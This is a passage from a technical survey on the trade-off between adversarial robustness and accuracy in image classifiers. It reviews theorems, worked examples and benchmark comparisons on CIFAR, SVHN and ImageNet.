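For SVHN, Yang and colleagues left out 3 of the 73,257 training images: two copies of one image with different labels, and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had similar flaws. The perturbation sizes usually tested are well below those at which the classes would overlap, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods rather than from the tasks themselves.

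They acknowledge that their theorem concerns every image that could occur, while the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Some images of different classes might lie closer together but be too rare to appear in a test set. This problem is serious because in thousands of dimensions almost any sample looks separated. Suppose we generate 10,000 images of pure noise, with 3,072 random values each, and label them by tossing a coin. Any two of these images almost certainly differ by more than 0.9 in at least one value. The sample therefore passes the separation test, and some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust on it, but no classifier can predict the labels of new noise images better than chance.

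Separation in a dataset thus means that the perturbation regions of its test images do not overlap. This removes one obstacle to combining accuracy with robustness, but it does not show that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on new images.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives a different reason for optimism, which is that human vision is both accurate and robust, since researchers choose perturbation budgets too small for people to notice the changes. This argument is weaker where people are less accurate than machines, as *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) notes they are on some benchmarks. The machines may score higher because they use fragile patterns that people ignore, in which case a robust model would have to give up that extra accuracy.

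### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task with this structure. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so this attacker cannot change its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

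Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can combine the advantages of both. Any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

robust accuracy ≤ pδ/(1 − p)

against an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 2η or more. For p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ:

| Accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The limit follows from what attacked inputs look like. Usually the strong feature is right and the attacker has made the weak ones point the wrong way. Without an attack, such disagreement occurs only when the strong feature is wrong, which is 5% of the time, and the right answer is then to follow the weak features. A classifier with 99% accuracy can err on at most 1 percentage point of this 5%, so it follows the weak features in at least four cases out of five. Under attack, 95% of inputs show the same disagreement, but now the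 strong feature is right. The classifier is therefore correct on at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all inputs. (It could instead spend its errors on inputs where all the features agree, but that would gain it much less.)

The theorem holds for every possible classifier and any amount of data, but only under certain assumptions about the task. If p is 1, the formula gives no limit, because the strong feature alone is enough for perfect accuracy. This is the case in Fawzi and colleagues' toy task, where the direction of the line determines the class and the slight shift in brightness is only a shortcut. The perturbation budget must also be at least 2η, which is large enough to reverse the weak features completely.

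Yang and colleagues object that the classes in this construction overlap, whereas those in real image datasets are separated. But the separation test could not detect this difference. In a sample from the construction with 10,000 weak features, any two points almost certainly differ by more than 3 in some feature, 50 times the budget of 0.06. The sample would look better separated than CIFAR-10, even though the theorem applies to it.

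Whether robustness must reduce accuracy depends on whether the features that survive an attack are enough to determine the label. Tsipras and colleagues looked for evidence in linear classifiers for MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels only weakly related to the label, while robust training did not. They could also make a classifier robust without adversarial training by letting it use only the pixels most closely related to the label. Adding more pixels raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness. These results match the mechanism of the construction, but only for linear classifiers, which cannot recognise the shapes that people use to read digits.

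### Moving a threshold

The most accurate classifier can differ from the most robust one even when the input is a single number. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, give an example with two equally common, normally distributed classes. Class 0 has mean 0 and standard deviation 9, and class 1 has mean 9 and standard deviation 4. The most accurate classifier assigns inputs between 3.65 and 18.78 to class 1. A second classifier uses a slightly wider interval for class 1.

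| Interval for class 1 | Accuracy | Accuracy if the attacker raises class 1's standard deviation to 7 | Robust accuracy at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.65 to 18.78 | 78.9% | 68.6% | 67.8% |
| 1.83 to 20.60 | 77.7% | 69.5% | 69.6% |

The classifier with the wider interval is less accurate on unaltered data but better under both kinds of attack. Al Makdah and colleagues consider an attacker who changes the mean or spread of a whole class. They define sensitivity as the fastest rate at which accuracy can change when one of these quantities changes. They do not use robust accuracy, which here follows directly from the two normal distributions.

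Their theorem relies on the fact that a smooth function is nearly flat around its maximum. A small shift away from the most accurate boundary therefore barely reduces accuracy. Sensitivity is usually not at its minimum at that boundary, so the same shift can lower it noticeably, producing a classifier that is less accurate but also less sensitive. The argument also implies that the first gains in robustness reduce accuracy only slightly.

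The theorem requires one of the rates to be strictly larger than the others. Al Makdah and colleagues show a case where two rates tie and the trade-off at the peak disappears, although it returns if sensitivity is defined by combining all the rates instead of taking the largest. Symmetry can also remove the conflict between accuracy and robust accuracy. If two equally common classes have the same spread, the threshold halfway between their means maximizes both, for any budget below half the distance between the means.

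With several features, the attacker can also change which features are worth using. Suppose the two classes are centred at (1.5, 0.3) and (−1.5, −0.3), with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each feature. The most accurate classifier weights the features 1.5 to 0.3. Its accuracy is 93.7%, and its robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 is 88.0%. At this budget an attacker can cancel the second feature's contribution, so the most robust classifier ignores that feature and has an accuracy of 93.3% and a robust accuracy of 88.5%. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for classes with normally distributed noise, adversarial training loses a fixed amount of accuracy in some cases and none in others, even with unlimited data. The loss occurs when the best weights under attack are not a multiple of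 the best weights without one.

### Flexible classifiers and small budgets

Some conflicts between robustness and accuracy arise only because the classifier is too simple. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) cites Nakkiran's result that, on one task, no linear classifier can have both low ordinary error and low robust error. Nakkiran argued that robustness conflicts with simplicity, not with accuracy.

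Morris and colleagues therefore allow classifiers of any shape and ask how far the boundary of the most robust one can lie from the boundary of the most accurate one. For two classes, they prove that the distance is at most a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners.

The most robust boundary differs from the most accurate one because robust error also counts correctly labelled inputs within ε of the boundary. A longer boundary usually has more of these inputs near it, so the most robust classifier tends to round off corners and bends. Both classes are equally likely at the most accurate boundary, so moving a smooth boundary by a distance proportional to ε raises the ordinary error only in proportion to ε².

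The proof assumes that the probability densities of the classes vary continuously and that the gap between them widens steadily with distance from the boundary. These assumptions can fail when labels are only slightly more predictable than chance, as a simplified version of an example by Chowdhury and Urner shows. Inputs are spread evenly over a rectangle of height 2, and the label is 1 with probability 0.55 in the upper half and 0.45 in the lower half. The most accurate classifier splits the rectangle in the middle and has an error of 0.45. Its robust error is ε + (1 − ε) × 0.45, because every input within ε of the split counts as an error. This is 0.494 at ε = 0.08 and 0.505 at ε = 0.1. A constant classifier has a robust error of 0.5 at any ε. Between these two values of ε, the most robust classifier therefore changes from the most accurate classifier to a constant one.

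For smooth boundaries, the constant in Morris and colleagues' bound is proportional to the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, the bound is therefore 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, times a factor that depends on the data. Two images can differ by at most 1 under ℓ∞, so the bound is informative only if that factor is below about 0.01. The theorem explains why the conflict fades as the budget shrinks, but it gives no usable figure for images.

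### Robust learning needs more data

Even if a classifier can be both accurate and robust, a developer has to find it using a limited number of examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a task where a single example is enough for high accuracy but not for robustness.

In a concrete version, there are 10,000 features. Each has a mean of +1 or −1 for one class and the opposite for the other, and noise with a standard deviation of 5. The learner reverses the signs of the training examples from the second class, averages all the examples, and uses the result as weights. With one training example, the weights are mostly noise, but the classifier's accuracy is above 99.9% because the noise largely cancels in the sum over 10,000 features.

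The noise in the weights doesn't cancel under attack. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, the attacker shifts every feature against the sign of its weight, so a weight that is pure noise helps the attack as much as a meaningful one. Robust accuracy is only around 50%. Averaging more examples shrinks the noise and raises robust accuracy, typically to about 93% with two examples and more than 99.9% with four.

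Schmidt and colleagues prove how the number of training examples needed for robustness grows with the number of features, d. When the noise is as large as it can be with one example still enough for ordinary accuracy, about ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d, every learning method has an expected robust error close to one half. But if every feature is either +1 or −1, a classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by first rounding each feature to the nearer of these values, and one example is enough for robustness too. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, which may be why robustness came so much sooner there than on CIFAR-10.

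These results show that robust accuracy can be lower than accuracy, but they do not show that pursuing robustness lowers accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues show how adversarial training can lower accuracy. They study linear regression, where the model predicts a number as a weighted sum of the features. In their setting, a model with no error exists, the training data contain no noise, and the examples added during training all have correct labels. When several sets of weights fit the data, the learner picks the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

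Suppose that the true weights are (2, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with the correct output 1. The learner returns (0, 0, 1), because nothing in the data requires the first two weights to be nonzero. Adding the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct output 2, forces the first two weights to sum to 2. The smallest solution splits this sum evenly, so the learner now returns (1, 1, 1). The first weight has moved closer to its true value, from 0 to 1, but the second, which was correct, is now off by 1.

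The effect on the error depends on how much each feature varies in new inputs. If the features are independent with mean zero, the expected squared error is the sum, over all features, of the squared error in the feature's weight times the feature's variance. If the first two features have variances of 1 and 10, adding the correct example raises the error from 4 × 1 = 4 to 1 × 1 + 1 × 10 = 11.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robustness and accuracy do not conflict in linear regression if the features vary equally and independently, or if the data are rich enough to determine every weight. The proof does not cover neural networks, but on CIFAR-10 adversarial training reduced accuracy less as they used more labelled images.

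Tsipras and colleagues saw what seems to be the opposite trend. Adversarial training improved accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but the benefit disappeared with more images, and eventually the robust models were less accurate than ordinary ones. A theoretical result by Min and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Raghunathan and colleagues, may explain the discrepancy. For small perturbations, the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. For perturbations large enough to change the true answer, the gap remains even with unlimited data. The two sets of experiments may have measured the rising and falling parts of the same curve.

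Unlabelled data can also help. In robust self-training, developers first train an ordinary model and use it to label extra images. They then train a robust model on the original and the newly labelled images together. For the linear regression above, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that a version of this method with unlimited unlabelled data is never less accurate than the ordinary model, and that its robust error equals its ordinary error. They also tried the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

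| Training | Extra images | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images raised both measures for the robust model, but it was still 4.6 points less accurate than the ordinary model trained on the same images. The theorem's guarantee did not hold for neural networks.

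Training for robustness to rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 73.9%, while accuracy on unaltered images was 95.0%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training. Whether robustness reduces accuracy therefore depends on the kind of perturbation as well as on the task.

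### Smoothness and generalisation in trained networks

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause of the trade-off in the training methods, and first suspected a lack of local smoothness. A network is locally smooth if its output scores change slowly near each input, and the local Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate at which they change there. If no score can change by more than 1 within distance r of an input, and the true class leads by more than 2 at that input, the predicted label cannot change within that distance.

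The other suspected cause was poor generalisation, meaning a large gap between results on training images and on test images. The table shows some of their results for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, with accuracies in per cent. Zhang and colleagues based TRADES on splitting robust error into mistakes and correct predictions that a small perturbation can change. Gradient regularisation penalises a loss that changes steeply around the training inputs.

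| Training | Accuracy, training images | Accuracy, test images | Under attack, training images | Under attack, test images | Local Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 426 |
| Gradient regularisation | 94.9 | 80.7 | 25.3 | 21.3 | 29 |
| Adversarial | 99.8 | 83.5 | 93.5 | 43.5 | 26 |
| TRADES | 98.9 | 84.5 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 13 |

The robust networks are much smoother than the ordinary one, but smoothness alone does not make a network robust. Gradient regularisation gives nearly the same Lipschitz constant as adversarial training but only half the accuracy under attack.

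The adversarially trained network labels 99.8% of its training images correctly, and 93.5% under attack, so it is flexible enough to be both accurate and robust on the same 50,000 photographs. Its accuracy under attack falls by half on new photographs. Schmidt and colleagues had found a similar drop of about 50 points.

Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to training methods, while Schmidt and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 is too small. To test whether better methods help, Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the accuracy of a TRADES network, trained with a lower weight on smoothness than in the table, from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the TRADES network's accuracy under attack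 from 48.6% to 52.3%. It also narrowed the gap in accuracy under attack between training and test images from 42.7 to 26.5 points, but mostly by lowering accuracy on the training images. With adversarial training, dropout raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.7 points but slightly lowered accuracy under attack.

Better methods and extra images both help, so these experiments cannot show how much of the loss comes from the methods and how much from a shortage of images. A large amount of data is not enough by itself to make a network robust. Salvatore and colleagues examined CLIP, a network trained on a massive collection of images and captions. The set of images that CLIP confidently matches to a description extends in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of the same kind of scene. CLIP was not trained to be robust, but even the most robust networks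 they studied accept far more images than people would. Networks have improved since 2020, and Bunzel finds that recent robust models come closer to the accuracy of ordinary ones, though the gap remains substantial.

### Regions fitted to each input

The conflict might also come from using the same perturbation budget for every input. Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, vary the size of the region of allowed perturbations from input to input. Pang and colleagues, in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, instead attribute the conflict to the definition of robust error and change which answer counts as correct at a perturbed input.

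They give an example with four points. On the left, a point of class 0 is 0.2 below a point of class 1. On the right, the corresponding gap is 1.1. If every point has the same perturbation budget, the left pair limits that budget to about 0.1. A classifier can then pass the robustness test even if its boundary runs just over 0.1 from a point on the right, where a margin of 0.55 is possible.

Under the adaptive definition of robustness, a classifier must keep the same label around an input out to the distance that the most accurate classifier does. The most accurate classifier meets this requirement automatically, so its adaptive robust error equals its ordinary error and the conflict between robustness and accuracy disappears. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) develops a similar idea, in which the goal is to find the most robust classifier among those with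 the highest possible accuracy.

The definition depends on the most accurate classifier, which nobody knows. Chowdhury and Urner therefore estimate each region from the data, setting its radius to a fraction of the distance to the nearest example of another class. If the fraction is at most one half, regions of different classes cannot overlap. They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on points from these regions approaches perfect accuracy as the data grow, provided that each input has only one possible label. The number of examples that guarantees this grows very quickly with the dimension d, because it contains the factor 3ᵈ × dᵈᐟ², which is about 6 billion for ten features. Morris and colleagues' result for finite data also requires a very large number of examples, at least about ε^(−1.5d), or 10¹⁵ for ten features and a budget ε of 0.1.

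In small experiments, Chowdhury and Urner trained networks with two layers of ten units on points drawn from the fitted regions. On all five artificial datasets, this gave a lower error than training on the original data alone. Only on S-figure did the best fixed radius do slightly better:

| Dataset | Original data | Best fixed radius | Fitted regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sines | 10.4% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
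| S-figure | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| NNN | 21.2% | 9.5% | 4.0% |
| Circles | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Boxes | 8.0% | 7.8% | 7.5% |

On six small real datasets, fitted regions had the lowest error or tied for it, but some differences were tiny. For heart disease, the error rates correspond to 6 mistakes instead of 7 on 43 test rows.

The adaptive definition also gives a weaker security guarantee, because an attacker does not make smaller changes to inputs near another class. In the example with four points, a classifier with a boundary halfway between the left pair passes the adaptive test, but an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can still cause errors on that pair. The definition removes the conflict between robustness and accuracy by not counting these errors, which is reasonable if the changes alter the true class but not if they leave it the same.

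### Theorems and measurements

| Claim | Status | Main assumptions or limits |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier is robust at two inputs of different classes whose regions overlap | Theorem | The original labels count as correct throughout the regions |
| Separated classes allow perfect accuracy and robustness | Theorem | The separation holds for all possible inputs, which no finite dataset can establish |
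| High accuracy can force low robust accuracy, even with unlimited data | Theorem for Tsipras and colleagues' task | The strong feature is sometimes wrong, and the attacker can reverse the weak ones |
| The most accurate threshold is not the least sensitive | Theorem | The input is a single number, and one rate of change is strictly the largest |
| The most robust boundary approaches the most accurate one as the budget shrinks | Theorem | Classifiers can take any shape, and the class densities meet regularity conditions |
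| Robustness can require far more examples than accuracy | Theorem for Schmidt and colleagues' task | The noise is normally distributed |
| Correct extra examples can raise ordinary error | Theorem for linear regression | The learner picks the smallest weights that fit |
| Present methods lose accuracy on image benchmarks, and more data or better training reduces the loss | Measurement | The results cover particular datasets, networks and attacks |

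No theorem here settles whether an ideal classifier for photographs must lose accuracy at the usual perturbation budgets. Measurements show that today's networks lose more accuracy than overlapping regions in the test sets can explain, because no regions overlap once a few faulty images are removed.

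## How much accuracy robust models give up

The robust models that exist are less accurate than the best ordinary ones, meaning models trained without regard to attack. The size of the loss depends on which ordinary model serves as the reference. The accuracy gap is

accuracy gap = accuracy of the robust model − accuracy of a stated ordinary model,

where both accuracies refer to unaltered test inputs. A negative gap is a loss. If B is the robust model in the running example and A the ordinary one, the gap is 0.8 − 0.9, or −10 points.

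The choice of reference model can even determine whether a robust model appears to lose or gain accuracy. Bunzel's comparison includes a robust WideResNet-70-16, an image classifier (the numbers in its name give its depth and width). It labels 95.51% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. That is 4.0 points below the best ordinary model and 3.4 points below the median model on a public leaderboard, but 0.2 points above an ordinary network of similar design.

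### The gap across 186 models

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), cited in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), compared the robustness of 18 ImageNet classifiers. Bunzel calculated the accuracy gap between each of the 186 models in four RobustBench rankings and several ordinary models used as references. Two of the references are the best and median ordinary models on Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. The same-year reference is the best ordinary result published by the end of the robust model's year. The same-architecture reference is an ordinary network of the same design, or of a similar one if nobody had published a figure for that design.

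The table gives mean accuracies in per cent and mean gaps in percentage points. The last column excludes designs that are only similar and gives the number of remaining models in brackets.

| Ranking | Models | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to same-year best | Gap to same architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −11.9 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41) |
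| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −29.4 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −17.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30) |

The accuracy gap is widest on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It is narrowest under ℓ2, which Bunzel attributes to the weaker attacks that a budget of 0.5 allows. The same-year gaps are almost equal to the gaps to the overall best because the accuracy records for ordinary models are old, dating from 2020 or earlier on CIFAR and from 2022 on ImageNet.

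On ImageNet, measuring the accuracy gap from the median ordinary model instead of the best one nearly halves it, because the 105 ordinary models on the list range from 38.1% to 91.0%. On CIFAR-10, this changes the gap little because the median ordinary model reaches 98.9%. A typical network is much less accurate (an ordinary ResNet-18, a common small design, reaches 93.02%), probably because people submit models to leaderboards to set records. The gap between robust and ordinary models of the same architecture comes closest to measuring how much accuracy robust training itself takes away.

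### Problems with the matched comparison

Of the 184 architecture matches, 94 pair a model with a similar design rather than the same one, and all 94 are in the CIFAR rankings. These inexact matches hardly affect the mean on CIFAR-10, but they seem to have introduced an error on CIFAR-100. Bunzel places the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which has an accuracy of 75.13%, 20.21 points below its match, which implies that the match has an accuracy of 95.34%. Bunzel gives exactly that figure for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the 95.34% is probably a CIFAR-10 result used by mistake. Against 80.75%, the gap would be 5.6 points. The mean of −14.0 for exact matches is therefore safer than −17.5, although it covers only ten models.

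Two networks with the same architecture may also differ in their training. About a quarter of the robust models in the ℓ∞ rankings for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 learned from extra data, while the ordinary references are standard published networks. Extra data can raise the accuracy of both kinds of model, so the comparison understates the accuracy loss. In Raghunathan and colleagues' experiment, a robust network trained with 500,000 extra images was 3.4 points less accurate than an ordinary network trained without them, but 4.6 points less accurate than one trained with them. On ImageNet, Bunzel's reference networks were trained with an older recipe, although versions trained with an improved recipe exist. Using the older versions also makes the gap look smaller.

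The means combine models from 2018 to 2024. On ImageNet, the mean gap to the best ordinary accuracy of the same year shrank from 25.0 points in 2019 to 13.7 in 2024. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, it shrank from 14.9 points in 2020 to 6.3 in 2023, then grew to 8.1 in 2024. The CIFAR-10 reference value for 2018 is unreliable, because Bunzel puts the best ordinary accuracy up to that year at 93.57% but uses 96.0% for WideResNet-28-10, a design from 2016.

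Some of Bunzel's figure captions contradict the tables. One puts every robust CIFAR-10 model below 64% accuracy on unaltered images, but the tables give a mean of 87.5%. The tables are more reliable because they match the accuracies listed for individual models.

The ten most robust models in each ranking are, on average, less accurate than the best ordinary model by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 5.7 on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. In each ranking, the average gap across all models is larger.

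### The most robust models

The networks with the highest robust accuracy in Bunzel's CIFAR rankings use MeanSparse, which thins out a network's internal features after training. Some transformers that Bunzel did not include have similar or higher robust accuracy and higher test accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images for *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. The table below also includes a large WideResNet from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained mostly on generated images for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law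 and Human-Alignment Studies*.

All robust accuracies in the table are results under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ budgets.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% | −5.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Transformer, Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | −3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | −5.8 |
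| CIFAR-100 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% | −21.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Transformer, Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% | −13.6 |
| ImageNet | Transformer, Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% | −7.1 |
| ImageNet | MeanSparse Swin-L (a transformer) | 78.80% | 62.12% | −12.2 |

On both CIFAR datasets, the model with the highest robust accuracy does not offer the best balance between robust and test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the transformer's robust accuracy is only 0.7 points lower than that model's, while its test accuracy is 7.3 points higher. On ImageNet, the billion-parameter transformer is 1.3 points more accurate than the median ordinary model on Bunzel's list.

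The MeanSparse networks may not lead the CIFAR rankings. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet-70-16 without MeanSparse first for CIFAR-100. RobustBench aims to report the best known estimate of each model's robust accuracy, which can be lower than the AutoAttack result if an attack designed for that model succeeds more often. Such an attack on the MeanSparse networks would explain the different order, but the ranks alone do not prove that there was one.

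### Data, scale and design

Among robust models, the more accurate ones also tend to be more robust. Of the four ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used, the weakest has an accuracy of 71.0% and a robust accuracy of 42.2%, and the strongest has 79.7% and 62.3%. The models differ in size and training, and a larger model or better training can raise both numbers, so this pattern doesn't show that the trade-off has disappeared.

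The trade-off is easier to see when little else changes. Wang and colleagues varied the number of attack steps in the final stage of training a mid-sized network. With one step, accuracy was 75.0% and robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 50.6%. With three steps, accuracy fell to 73.0% and robust accuracy rose to 52.5%.

Small networks trained without extra images can lose far more accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists 54.10% accuracy and 25.16% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 for PreActResNet-18, a small network. Bunzel gives 72.92% accuracy for the ordinary version, so the accuracy gap is about 19 points.

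Training on generated images has made a large difference. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and images from a pool of 50 million generated by a diffusion model. They measured robust accuracy with a 40-step PGD attack, which is somewhat weaker than AutoAttack.

| Share of generated images | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
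| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Accuracy and robust accuracy both rose by about 17 points. The effect would probably be smaller for a WideResNet, since transformers need more data to avoid overfitting. But Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a WideResNet entirely on generated images, and it reached 93.27% accuracy and 71.7% robust accuracy.

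Larger networks and longer training add a few more points. With a larger transformer and five times as many passes through the data, Wu and colleagues raised accuracy from 94.35% to 95.76% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 74.97%. Wang and colleagues used about five times as many parameters and a thousand times as many images as earlier work on ImageNet, and raised the record for robust accuracy by 11.4 points. To limit the computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with weak attacks, and only a short final stage at full size with stronger ones. In a test on the mid-sized network, shrinking the images cut the computation by three quarters and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0 points.

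Changes in design and training method can improve robustness without more data. On ImageNet, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) raised one transformer's accuracy from 62.34% to 69.10% and its robust accuracy from 28.81% to 34.62%. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) raised robust accuracy by 13.08 points and accuracy by 0.66, using weaker data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), stronger regularisation and a perturbation budget that grows during training. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that even minor changes, such as a different first stage for processing the image, significantly affect robustness.

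These results do not show that the accuracy given up for robustness has fallen by the same amount, because an ordinary network may also benefit from more data or a better training method. A fair comparison would train an ordinary network with the same data and method.

### A forecast for further computing

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far scale alone can go. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images of varying quality, then fitted formulas to the results. For perfect generated data, one of them is

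loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, but E remains however large both become. The loss mixes errors on unaltered and attacked images, and Bartoldson and colleagues converted it into a forecast of robust accuracy.

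The formulas helped make training more efficient. The previous record holder, a WideResNet with 267 million parameters, had a robust accuracy of 70.69%. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% using the same amount of computation. The best of the new networks required more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

The forecast for further scaling is much less encouraging, with robust accuracy rising slowly and levelling off near 90%. Matching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The exact figures deserve little confidence because they are extrapolated over nearly nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks. But *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also found diminishing returns, with each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set improving performance less than the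 one before. The forecast does not cover accuracy on unaltered images, so it does not predict whether the gap will close.

The human accuracy figure of 90.46% comes from a small study in which three members of the research team classified the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. This average is an upper estimate for these images because it assumes that people would classify the other 7,371 correctly. An attack designed to fool people, rather than the network, might lower their accuracy further.

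Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning they no longer fit their original labels. An image counted as valid if at least two of four raters (the three people and GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person did with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, the network chose the same wrong class as most of the people. This is evidence against the assumption that a budget of 8/255 is too small to change the true label.

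Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Some increase was inevitable, because the team looked for invalid images only among the network's failures. Images counted as correct may also no longer fit their labels, and removing those would lower the score.

### Robust accuracy and the dimension of class regions

The link that Salvatore and colleagues found between robust accuracy and the dimension of a network's class regions rests on a specific way of measuring dimension. To sample a region, they start from random noise and repeatedly change the image to raise the probability of the class until it exceeds 0.9. They then measure how widely the samples spread:

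dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²),

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the dimension is 3. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates.

By this measure, the dimension is about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 250 for the most robust ones. Real photographs of a class have a dimension of only about 10 (a different estimation method gives 20). In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the dimension ranges from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and all the samples look like noise. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the dimension is 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and their samples are recognisable.

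Salvatore and colleagues found the same relationship on ImageNet among networks with at least 70% accuracy. They set this minimum to separate the effect of robustness from differences in ordinary accuracy. They did not measure how much accuracy a network loses as its class regions shrink.

The threshold of 0.9 may exaggerate the differences between networks. When robust networks classify a CIFAR-10 image correctly, they typically give the correct class a probability of 0.6 to 0.7, while ordinary networks often give it 0.95 or more. The threshold therefore selects unusually confident cases for a robust network but typical ones for an ordinary network.

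### Other kinds of data

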